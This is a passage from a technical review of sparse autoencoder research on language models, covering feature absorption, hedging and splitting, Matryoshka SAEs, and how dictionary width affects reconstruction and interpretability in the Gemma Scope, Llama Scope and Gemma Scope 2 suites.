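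The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token and changing the original token has no effect. But spelling is an extreme case, because every instance of "short" starts with S and few concepts have such strict hierarchies. The toy model suggests that looser hierarchies produce weaker absorption, so the rate for first letters shouldn't be read as the rate for latents in general.

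Absorption also affects attempts to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a token's real first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. On average, the edit worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. However, some tokens changed completely and others not at all.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

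Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that using a narrow dictionary to avoid absorption causes a different fault. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, a latent for one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. This is similar to the mixing that occurs when L0 is too low.

Suppose an SAE has no biases and a single latent whose encoder row and decoder column point in the same direction. The input is p alone on 30% of tokens, p + c on 10%, and zero otherwise. A latent pointing along p leaves a squared error of 1 whenever c is present, or 0.10 on average. The best direction is p + 0.30c, which lowers the average error to 0.07 by reconstructing p + c considerably better and p slightly worse. The latent then represents neither "p" nor "p and c". A larger sparsity penalty doesn't move it back to p, because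 the latent is active on the same tokens either way.

Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, even without a strict hierarchy. In toy experiments with two features and one latent, the latent learned one feature plus a negative component of the other when the two were negatively correlated. When they were positively correlated, it picked up a positive component under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the features were independent, the latent learned only its own feature, and the decoder bias took on the other feature's average. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in the correlated cases.

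| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Requires | A hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Latents for both features | Yes | No |
| Encoder and decoder | Change differently | Change alike |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, added 64 latents to each and continued training. They also trained a copy of each SAE on the same tokens without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder column should lose some of the direction that a new latent represents. They measured how far the old columns moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. The result was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536.

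Some of that decline may come from the measure. The number of new latents, 64, is half the number of old ones in the narrowest SAE and a thousandth in the widest. If each new latent affects only a few old ones, the average movement per old latent will fall with width even if hedging is just as severe in the latents it affects. Random directions may also be too easy a baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and training noise would tend to move columns along the high-variance directions.

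In one example, a latent added to an SAE of 8,192 latents came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking stylesheets and other files. This is what hedging predicts for a general feature and a specific one. The argument from the loss function is also convincing, since an SAE is very unlikely to have a latent for every feature in a language model.

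### Whether any width gives canonical units

An intermediate width might avoid these faults and give the right dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of different widths, mainly eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

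Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by inserting a latent from a wider SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked and is called novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. In that case, the latent can replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE instead of being added alongside them.

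The researchers sorted the wider SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder column in the narrower SAE, because testing every combination would take too long. In GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By adding these novel latents and then swapping in the rest in groups, they could move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping usually lowered it because the wider SAE represented the same information with fewer active latents.

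Every narrower SAE in the sequence was therefore incomplete. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the wider SAE's latents were novel when the width doubled, so most of the wider dictionary would cover what the narrower one already represented.

Some of the restated latents were close to several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues then trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These directions often resembled latents from narrower SAEs. By this test, the latents in wide SAEs are not atomic.

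The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their latents are not atomic. A meta-SAE shows that decoder columns share components, but a language model might still have a single feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germans. Both results make it less likely that a wide enough SAE will learn a single correct set of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

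### Agreement between random seeds

Uniqueness is easier to test, by training the same SAE twice with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs with 131,000 latents on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward (MLP) layers. Only 30% of the latents appeared across the runs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

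A low match rate can exaggerate how much two SAEs disagree. Suppose each SAE represents a circle with four latents at right angles, but the second set is rotated by 45° from the first. Each set can reconstruct every point on the circle, yet the closest pair of latents across the two sets has a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a test requiring 0.8 would find no matches.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Unstable latents individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. In synthetic data, SAEs with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional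 subspace but divided it into different latents.

The two findings are compatible because the first gives every latent equal weight, while the second accounts for how much each contributes. The 30% figure matters less to someone studying a frequent, stable latent than to someone cataloguing the whole dictionary. But if a finding depends on one rare latent, checking that the latent reappears under another seed would be sensible.

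### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell derives splitting, absorption and hedging from one theory. Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible code for every input, and looks for dictionaries that no small change can improve.

For two latents i and j that are both sometimes inactive, the condition is that

−cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

lies between the smallest and the largest value of fⱼ/f̄ⱼ − 1 on tokens where latent i is inactive. Here f̄ⱼ is latent j's average value over all tokens. When latent j is inactive, the expression is −1. If latent j is sometimes inactive and sometimes strongly active while latent i is off, the range covers every possible cosine, and the pair passes.

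Now let i be the latent for p and j the latent for c, before any absorption. Whenever p is absent, c is absent too, so the expression is always −1. The pair passes only if the cosine is 1, meaning the two directions are identical. A dictionary with separate directions for a general feature and its specific case can therefore never be optimal. The instability is the same as before. Because the general latent is always on when the specific one is, training can lower its value there slightly and tilt the specific latent's column to compensate.

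Absorption removes the problem because the general latent is now off when the specific one is on. With c present on 5% of tokens, the range runs from −1 to 19, which includes the actual value of −0.71. Splitting works for the same reason, since it turns the general feature into mutually exclusive categories. On this view, an absorbed latent is one more category in a split, namely "starts with S, but isn't any of the words with their own latents".

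A second condition limits which features a dictionary can leave out. If it has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog latent must contain some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are orthogonal. Dorrell's theory predicts this effect, called hedging, without assuming any particular encoder.

The theory also implies that splitting continues past moderate widths. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary has one for every distinct direction in which activations lie from the decoder bias. Extra latents stop helping only when every activation's remaining error has length at most λ/2, where λ is the L1 penalty coefficient. Soft thresholding sets a single feature to zero below this same cut-off.

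Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations did appear on text unlike the training data, such as code or French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loanwords in English fired so often on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Researchers could therefore use the check to detect when an SAE doesn't fit a new dataset.

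Passing it is weak evidence that the latents match real features, since a dictionary full of absorbed latents also passes. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for L1 SAEs, not for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. They are mainly useful for interpreting what SAEs find. If an optimal dictionary can't contain a plain hierarchy, the absence of hierarchies in trained SAEs is no evidence that language models lack them.

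### Matryoshka SAEs

If the loss function causes absorption, changing the loss might prevent it. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, does this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues compute the loss as follows:

1. Compute one sparse code for the whole dictionary, using BatchTopK.
2. Reconstruct the activation from the decoder bias and the first 2,048 latents only, and record the squared error.
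3. Add the contribution of the next 4,096 latents and record the error again. Repeat this for the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536 latents.
4. Minimise the sum of the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents.

The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, so training favours common, general features there. The last 34,816 affect only one, so they can represent details.

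The example with p and c shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is in a later group. On an input p + c, the first group alone leaves an error of 1 if the general latent is active, because c is missing, and an error of 2 if it is silent. The full dictionary can reconstruct the input exactly in both cases, so absorption adds no error when the loss only includes the full reconstruction. When the loss also includes the first group's error, absorption adds 1 to it on every such input.

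Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens and compared them with other designs trained on the same data. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption tenfold but explained two percentage points less variance. The language model's prediction loss was comparable for the two designs at higher L0. Training the Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer. They also showed less composition. In a related experiment with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their decoder columns, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

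Automated interpretability scores were about the same for the two designs despite the large difference in absorption. This is expected, because the test rarely includes inputs on which a latent should activate but doesn't. Matryoshka SAEs also had no clear advantage in models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can compare latents with the state of the board.

Changing the number of groups or their weights shifts the trade-off between prediction loss and absorption. With three groups instead of five, prediction loss improved and absorption got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but prediction loss and interpretability scores were significantly worse. Giving the small groups less weight brought prediction loss close to BatchTopK's, but again increased absorption.

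Hedging remains a problem because the first group is itself a narrow SAE. In the single-latent example above, the best direction for the inner dictionary was p + 0.30c. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, and that the two can partly cancel. Hedging adds some of c to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner loss a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents.

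On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest of the five levels had a weight of 0.32. Over ten seeds, these weights did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. Scores on spurious correlation removal were better with higher weights, which they couldn't explain. Chanin's later audit found targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal unreliable, so the sparse probing result is more useful. No single set of weights can balance the two faults for every latent, because features differ in how often they occur together.

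*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting in Matryoshka training keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### A test with known features

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on first-letter features may not extend to other kinds of features. In SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to hierarchies. These hierarchies start with 128 top-level features and extend three levels below them, and each feature above the bottom level has four more specific children. A child can occur only when its parent does, and children of the same parent never occur together.

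Of the five designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs learned the most accurate latents. Their latents were the best detectors of the known features and had the most accurate decoder directions, but the SAEs reconstructed poorly. The ranking held when the researchers varied the hierarchy's depth, the strength of the correlations and other properties of the data. At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs lost some of their advantage because many of their latents died.

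Even so, the SAEs' average F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The probes had some advantage because, unlike the SAEs, they learned from labels. But the synthetic features are all linear directions, so curved features can't explain the SAEs' errors.

Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. They reconstructed best but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction of these SAEs improved while their latents got worse. Their more powerful encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between features to lower the error.

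The benchmark doesn't show how these results change with width. All the SAEs in the main comparison had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs on language models are probably also too narrow, but it means hedging affects every design. Wider SAEs trained on the same data would show more directly when absorption becomes the larger problem.

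### Splitting as a choice of resolution

Feature splitting is not always a problem. Chanin and colleagues note that separate latents for uppercase and lowercase "L" are easy to identify, and that a researcher might want either the pair or a single latent, depending on the question. One latent for code may be enough to study how a model handles code in general, while a search for a particular security flaw needs more specific latents.

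Bussmann and colleagues object that the language model may itself use the general feature. If the model treats all punctuation alike at some step, an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks has no single latent for that feature. The general direction remains only as a component of each specific latent, so a researcher tracing that step would see one effect as many small ones.

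The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that any single resolution is correct. A model could use "punctuation" in one layer and "comma" in another, and a dictionary that represents only one of them would misdescribe one of the layers. The objection is a reason to prefer dictionaries that keep both levels, as Matryoshka SAEs are designed to do.

Absorption is harder to defend than splitting as a choice of resolution. Grouping split latents restores the general concept, but this helps with absorption only if one knows which specific latents represent the missing part of the concept. Anyone using a latent as a detector, for instance of deception, should therefore test it on labelled cases it might miss, including unusual cases that may have their own latents.

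## What Gemma Scope and Llama Scope trained and found

Much of the work on wide dictionaries relies on three open collections of SAEs, because few research groups can afford to train hundreds of their own. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in late 2025. A team mostly from Fudan University released Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B in 2024.

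The Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 teams all found that wider SAEs reconstruct activations better. The first two teams did not compare interpretability across widths, although people often cite their work as evidence that wider SAEs are also more interpretable. The Gemma Scope 2 team did make that comparison and found no significant effect.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
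|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Sites | Residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs | Residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs | Residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K and 128K | 16K to 1M |
| Expansion factors (residual stream) | 4.6x to 455x | 8x and 32x | 3x to 1,638x |
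| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK in training, JumpReLU afterwards | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity method | L0 penalty | K lowered to 50 | Quadratic L0 penalty plus frequency penalty |
| Training tokens per SAE | 4, 8 or 16 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| L0 | Several values per width | 50 on average | Targets from 10 to 150 |

The widths are powers of two, which the teams abbreviate differently. Llama Scope's "128K" and Gemma Scope's "131K" both mean 131,072 latents, and "256K" and "262K" both mean 262,144.

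For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at every layer and site, 16K and 65K on Gemma 2 2B and 16K and 131K on Gemma 2 9B. These make up 408 combinations of width, layer and site, which cover nearly all of the main release. Most combinations have SAEs at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. SAEs with a million latents exist only for the residual stream, at three layers of each of these two models. Gemma Scope 2 has 16K and 256K SAEs at every layer, and million-latent SAEs for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

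Llama Scope's total of 256 comes from 32 layers, four positions and two widths. One position is for transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation, so strictly speaking the suite has 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders.

### Three training recipes

Lieberum and colleagues used the JumpReLU recipe and L0 penalty from *Jumping Ahead*, and varied λ to get different levels of sparsity. They computed the language model's activations once and stored them on disk, which took about 100 tebibytes for a single site in Gemma 2 9B and about 20,000 tebibytes for the whole project. The project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. One batch for a 131K SAE took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. Storing activations reduces the compute needed to compare SAEs, because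 every width and every λ can use the same data.

The Llama Scope team generated activations during training instead. Each GPU runs a copy of Llama to fill a buffer with activations, and the SAE trains on half of them before Llama refills the buffer. This lets researchers train an SAE on an 8B model with a single A100 GPU and no large disk. However, Llama must process the same text again for each additional width.

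Llama Scope trained TopK SAEs, with no L0 or L1 penalty. K started at 4,096, the dimension of the residual stream, and was lowered to 50 over the first 10% of training. In a test at layer 15 without this schedule, the latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through training, and the reconstruction error took longer to reach the same final level.

After training, He and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 latents are active on an average token. This made almost no difference to reconstruction, but the threshold makes the SAEs easy to misdescribe. For example, Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page lists an 8x SAE's architecture as "jumprelu", although its threshold was not learned. Results from Llama Scope are therefore evidence about TopK training, not about L0 penalties or learned thresholds.

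For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept most of the Gemma Scope recipe but changed the loss to use the quadratic L0 penalty, the additional frequency penalty and a version of the Matryoshka loss. They also raised λ to its full value over 50,000 updates instead of 10,000. They initialized each SAE for an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model from the matching SAE for the pretrained model, then trained it further on the instruction-tuned model's own responses.

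Because of these differences, only comparisons within a suite come close to isolating the effect of width. For example, a 131K SAE from Llama Scope and a 262K SAE from Gemma Scope 2 also differ in language model, training data, loss and activation function.

### Width and reconstruction

Lieberum and colleagues trained a set of SAEs to study width, using the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs at every power of two from 2¹⁴ (16,384) to 2¹⁹ (524,288) latents, with the same values of λ at each width. On the 9B model, wider SAEs had a lower delta LM loss at a given L0. The set excludes the million-latent SAEs because they used other values of λ.

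The comparison isn't entirely even, because the narrowest SAEs trained on half as many tokens as the others. The last column below shows how often an average latent would be active during training if L0 were 50 throughout:

| Latents | Training tokens | Activations per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 12.2 million |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 12.2 million |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 3.1 million |
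| 524,288 | 8 billion | 0.76 million |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 0.76 million |

The dictionary of width 32,768 was trained on twice as much data as the one of width 16,384, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to width. The same problem affects comparisons at most other Gemma Scope sites, where one of the two available widths is 16,384.

Among the SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, the bias probably favors the narrower ones instead. If the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as M^0.65, as it did on GPT-4, an SAE with 524,288 latents would need about six times as many tokens as one with 32,768. Unequal training data can't explain why the wider SAEs in this group did better, and more training would probably have increased their advantage.

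Llama Scope found the same pattern on Llama. At the same L0, the 32x SAEs explained more variance than the 8x SAEs and raised the language model's loss less when their reconstructions replaced its activations. But even the 32x SAEs lost a noticeable amount of information. Replacing the residual stream after layer 15 with a 32x SAE's reconstruction raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.162, which corresponds to an 18% increase in perplexity.

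McDougall and colleagues report in Gemma Scope 2 that wider dictionaries and higher L0 both improved reconstruction on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. The finding therefore holds in all three suites, which use different language models and different ways of enforcing sparsity.

In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs reconstruct the first few tokens of a text almost perfectly, but the error then rises and gradually levels off. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern at other widths.

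They also measured how evenly the active latents contribute to predicting the next token. They estimated each latent's effect on the correct token's score, converted these effects into an effective number of latents, and divided that by L0. If 50 latents are active but their effects are as concentrated as those of 10 equally important latents, the result is 0.2. The effects became more diffuse as L0 rose, but how diffuse they were didn't seem to depend on the number of latents in the dictionary.

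### Why the reconstruction figures don't compare across suites

Llama Scope calculates explained variance without subtracting the mean activation, so its figures tend to be higher than 1 − FVU. A Llama Scope SAE with an explained variance of 0.7 could therefore have an FVU above 0.3, and it doesn't necessarily reconstruct activations better than a Gemma Scope SAE with an FVU of 0.35.

Even two FVU figures can mean different things if one direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to unusually large values that language models produce in a few dimensions, often at the first token. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it makes the total error look small. If this direction holds a share w of the variance, the FVU on everything else is approximately

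FVU / (1 − w)

In an extreme case, TopK SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Gemma Scope 2 is less affected. Delisle and Tan found that its FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times its total FVU, so a total FVU of 0.15 would correspond to about 0.32 outside that direction. In some other released SAEs, normalising the activations makes the difference between the two FVUs much smaller.

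For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. He et al. excluded the start-of-document marker from training, so Llama Scope probably avoids most of this problem. Its uncentred formula is a separate obstacle to comparison.

Neither problem should change how widths rank within a suite. At a given site, SAEs of every width reconstruct the same activations, so any choice of denominator divides all their errors by the same number. The dominant direction also inflates their scores by nearly the same factor, as long as every SAE reconstructs it well.

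### Fewer active latents than with an L1 penalty

For Llama Scope, He et al. also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty as a baseline. On the residual stream after layers 7, 15 and 23, the TopK SAEs reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while matching or improving explained variance and delta LM loss. Results were similar at the other layers and sites.

Part of the threefold reduction probably comes from removing the many barely active latents typical of L1-trained SAEs, so it may overstate how much better the dictionary is. He et al. mention this as one likely cause, along with less shrinkage. They also found that the decoder columns of a TopK SAE were much closer to those of an L1-trained SAE than chance would predict. This suggests that the two SAEs learned largely similar directions and differed more in how they used them.

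The L1 baseline also used the same values as the TopK SAEs for its other hyperparameters. This keeps the comparison simple, but settings that suit TopK may not be the best for an L1 penalty.

### Rarer latents and the Brexit example

In both 2024 suites, most latents in the wider SAEs were active less often than those in the narrower ones. Gemma Scope measured how often latents were active over about 20 million tokens on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with an L0 of about 50. Llama Scope compared its 8x and 32x SAEs at three layers.

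This shift occurs mostly because a wider SAE has more latents but the same L0. At an L0 of 50, the average frequency must fall from 0.31% with 16,384 latents to 0.01% with 524,288. It would fall whether the new latents represented rare features that the narrow SAE missed or fragments of features it already had. In Gemma Scope, a cluster of dense latents, which fire very frequently, remained even in the wider SAEs.

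One of Llama Scope's quality checks is that fewer than 2% of latents should be active on more than 10% of tokens. In both its 32K and 128K dictionaries, an SAE with an L0 of 50 passes this check automatically. L0 is the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so fewer than 500 latents can be active that often, which is 1.5% of the 32K dictionary and 0.4% of the 128K one.

He and colleagues examined one group of related latents at layer 15 to find out whether wider SAEs learn anything new. They started with a latent in the 8x TopK SAE that responds to major historical events, especially harmful ones. They then collected the latents whose decoder columns were most similar to that latent's, taking six from each of two 8x SAEs (one TopK, one L1-trained) and 24 from the 32x TopK SAE. GPT-4o described each of the 36 latents from the texts that activated it most strongly.

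The descriptions included wars, pandemics, hurricanes and the September 11 attacks. One latent in the 32x SAE responded only to Brexit, while the closest latent in the 8x SAEs was a general one for historical movements. Llama Scope concludes that wider SAEs can learn entirely new features, not just common combinations of old ones.

The example shows that the wider SAE has a more specific latent, but not that this latent is new. The result could look the same if the historical movements latent had split into several specific ones. A better test would be to add the Brexit latent to the 8x SAE and see whether its reconstruction of texts about Brexit improves. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-2 SAEs. One group of latents also can't show how many of the additional 98,304 latents are new.

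The example also doesn't show that wider SAEs are more interpretable. A latent for historical movements covers more topics than a latent for Brexit, but it can still have a clear explanation that predicts its activations well. Someone searching for Brexit would find the wider SAE more useful because it has a Brexit latent, even if its latents were harder to explain on average.

Lieberum and colleagues are more cautious about extra width. They see better reconstruction as a reason to use the widest practical SAE, but splitting as one sign that wide SAEs don't always use their additional latents for new features. The sparsity penalty may instead encourage wide SAEs to represent frequent combinations of features. They consider it unclear whether this helps or harms practical uses, and released SAEs of several widths partly so that others could investigate.

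### Which latents received interpretability ratings

Gemma Scope's interpretability results are the human and automated ratings from *Jumping Ahead*, which Lieberum and colleagues reproduce for completeness. All the rated SAEs had 131K latents, so the ratings compare SAE designs but not widths from 16K to 524K.

Llama Scope also left part of its width range unrated, in its case the wider 32x SAEs, which supplied the Brexit latent. It sampled 768 latents for rating, 128 from each of six 8x residual-stream SAEs, with one TopK and one L1-trained SAE at each of layers 7, 15 and 23.

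GPT-4o described each latent from the 20 contexts that activated it most strongly and rated the consistency of those contexts from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The scores did not differ significantly between TopK and L1-trained SAEs. He et al. checked some latents by hand and agreed with the automated result that about 10% were uninterpretable.

The other 90% weren't necessarily clearly interpretable, because a score of 2 meant a broad theme without much structure, and the manual check didn't distinguish between scores of 2 and 5. The method also ignores weaker activations, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and never tests whether a description predicts activations on new text. They didn't apply it to the 32x SAEs, though doing so would still have allowed a rough comparison of widths.

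McDougall and colleagues scored SAEs of different widths for Gemma Scope 2, using a form of detection scoring. On the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, neither greater width nor higher L0 significantly affected the scores. The wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but this test detected no change in how easy their latents were to explain.

### How far the Gemma 3 1B result reaches

The comparison covers one of the five model sizes and one of the three sites. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but don't report how interpretability varies with width in any of the larger ones. Width could matter more in those models, because a larger model may represent more rare and specific features.

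Even the narrowest SAE in the comparison has a dictionary that is large relative to its model. Gemma 3 1B's residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, so 16,384 latents give an expansion factor of 14, and about a million give 910. Llama Scope's 8x SAEs would fall below this range, and the comparison would miss any change in interpretability between 2x and 10x.

The Matryoshka loss may also have reduced differences between widths by protecting general latents, and the frequency penalty may have done so by removing dense ones, so ordinary JumpReLU or TopK SAEs might behave differently. McDougall and colleagues confirm that the nesting affects what the latents do, since those near the start of the dictionary were active much more often than later ones.

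They don't report a statistical test for the effect of width, so by no "significant" effect they may only mean that the plotted scores showed no clear trend. A small effect would also be easy to miss, because similar scores varied so much between runs in Chanin's audit. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0, and comparing their scores would help to show how much the scores vary by chance.

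Rarer latents scored slightly higher than frequent ones in the same model's SAEs, and latents in a wide SAE are rarer on average. A wider SAE could therefore plausibly score slightly higher, if rarity itself makes latents easier to explain.

There are at least two ways to reconcile these results. The effect of frequency may be too small to show up in an average over the dictionary. Or latents that fire equally often may be slightly less interpretable in wider SAEs, which would cancel the benefit of rarity. Comparing the scores of latents with the same frequency at several widths would help distinguish these explanations.

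Even with a flat score, the wider SAEs may also have had faults that detection scoring misses, such as wrong decoder directions or more absorption. Matryoshka training should limit absorption, but the interpretability scores don't show whether it did.

### The widths the developers recommend

The SAE width that the Gemma Scope 2 team recommends depends on the task. In the instructions for the Gemma 3 4B release, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend 64K or 256K latents with a medium L0 of 30 to 60. The post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests 262K latents and a medium L0 for finding latents related to a behaviour. For tracing how a model computes an answer, it says that wider transcoders allow a richer analysis, but that 16K may be preferable because wider ones can require very large computing resources.

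This advice seems to rest on practical experience, since neither page cites a test of which width works best. The instructions suggest browsing latents on Neuronpedia to get a sense of what each width offers. That is sensible for someone looking for a particular concept, but their impressions will depend heavily on which latents they happen to look at.

### Other open suites from 2026

More recent collections have not filled the gap. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents TopK SAEs for the residual streams of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. All the SAEs for the five dense models have an expansion factor of 16. The two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, also have SAEs with an expansion factor of 64.

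The 64x SAEs keep 100 latents active per token, while the 16x SAEs for the same models keep 50, so comparing them would mix the effects of width and L0. A 64x SAE would probably reconstruct better even if the extra width were useless, because it can use twice as many latents per token. *Qwen-Scope* says the greater width is meant to capture finer-grained structure, but its account of the training does not compare the interpretability of the two widths.

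*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes another suite, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, that allows a fairer comparison of reconstruction. Its JumpReLU SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B have 16K or 65K latents, with target L0s of 80 and 160 at each width. On attention outputs, the 65K SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16K SAEs. At layer 2, they also explained relatively little variance at both target L0s.

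The paper suggests that the wider dictionary splits stable features into less consistent fragments and makes absorption worse, but poor training seems more likely to be the main cause. A 65K SAE could copy the 16K one and leave its other latents inactive, which would give the same reconstruction at the same L0. If it does worse, training has failed to find an available solution. The paper mentions optimisation difficulty as a possible factor at layer 2, but doesn't test any of these explanations. It also leaves broader evaluations of interpretability to future work.

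*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs to examine how latents respond when a text changes in script, wording, language or meaning. When the study repeated its main analysis at a second width, the results on Gemma 3 27B with 262K latents were nearly identical to those with 16K, including the pattern across layers. This is evidence that one kind of finding can hold across a sixteenfold change in width in a much larger model than Gemma 3 1B. The comparison didn't measure whether latents are easier to explain at one width than at the other.

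## Whether wider dictionaries give more interpretable latents

People who recommend wide dictionaries usually reason as follows:

1. At the same L0, a wider SAE reconstructs activations better.
2. An SAE that reconstructs better is closer to the features the language model itself uses.
3. With more latents available, each latent covers a narrower concept.
4. A narrower concept is easier to explain.

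The argument's conclusion can be either that the average latent becomes more interpretable or that more concepts have a latent, and people often confuse the two. For example, 90% of the latents in a dictionary of 10,000 might have a good explanation, but only 70% of those in a dictionary of 100,000. The average latent would then be less interpretable in the wider dictionary, but that dictionary would have 70,000 explainable latents, compared with 9,000 in the narrower one.

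### Problems with the argument

Reconstruction improved with width in all three open suites and in the scaling experiments on GPT-4. But good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. On synthetic data, SAEs can reconstruct well with the wrong directions, and results on real language models don't support the inference either. When Karvonen and colleagues ranked seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B by loss recovered at an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth. Yet these SAEs had the least absorption and the best scores on RAVEL and one-latent probing in the usual range of L0. If we can't use reconstruction to judge which design has better latents, we probably can't use it to judge which width does either.

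Latents tend to become narrower as the dictionary widens. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. But not every latent in a wider SAE is a narrower version of one in a smaller SAE. The two wider SAEs also have a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco latents, and none of the nearest latents in the narrowest SAE seems related to them.

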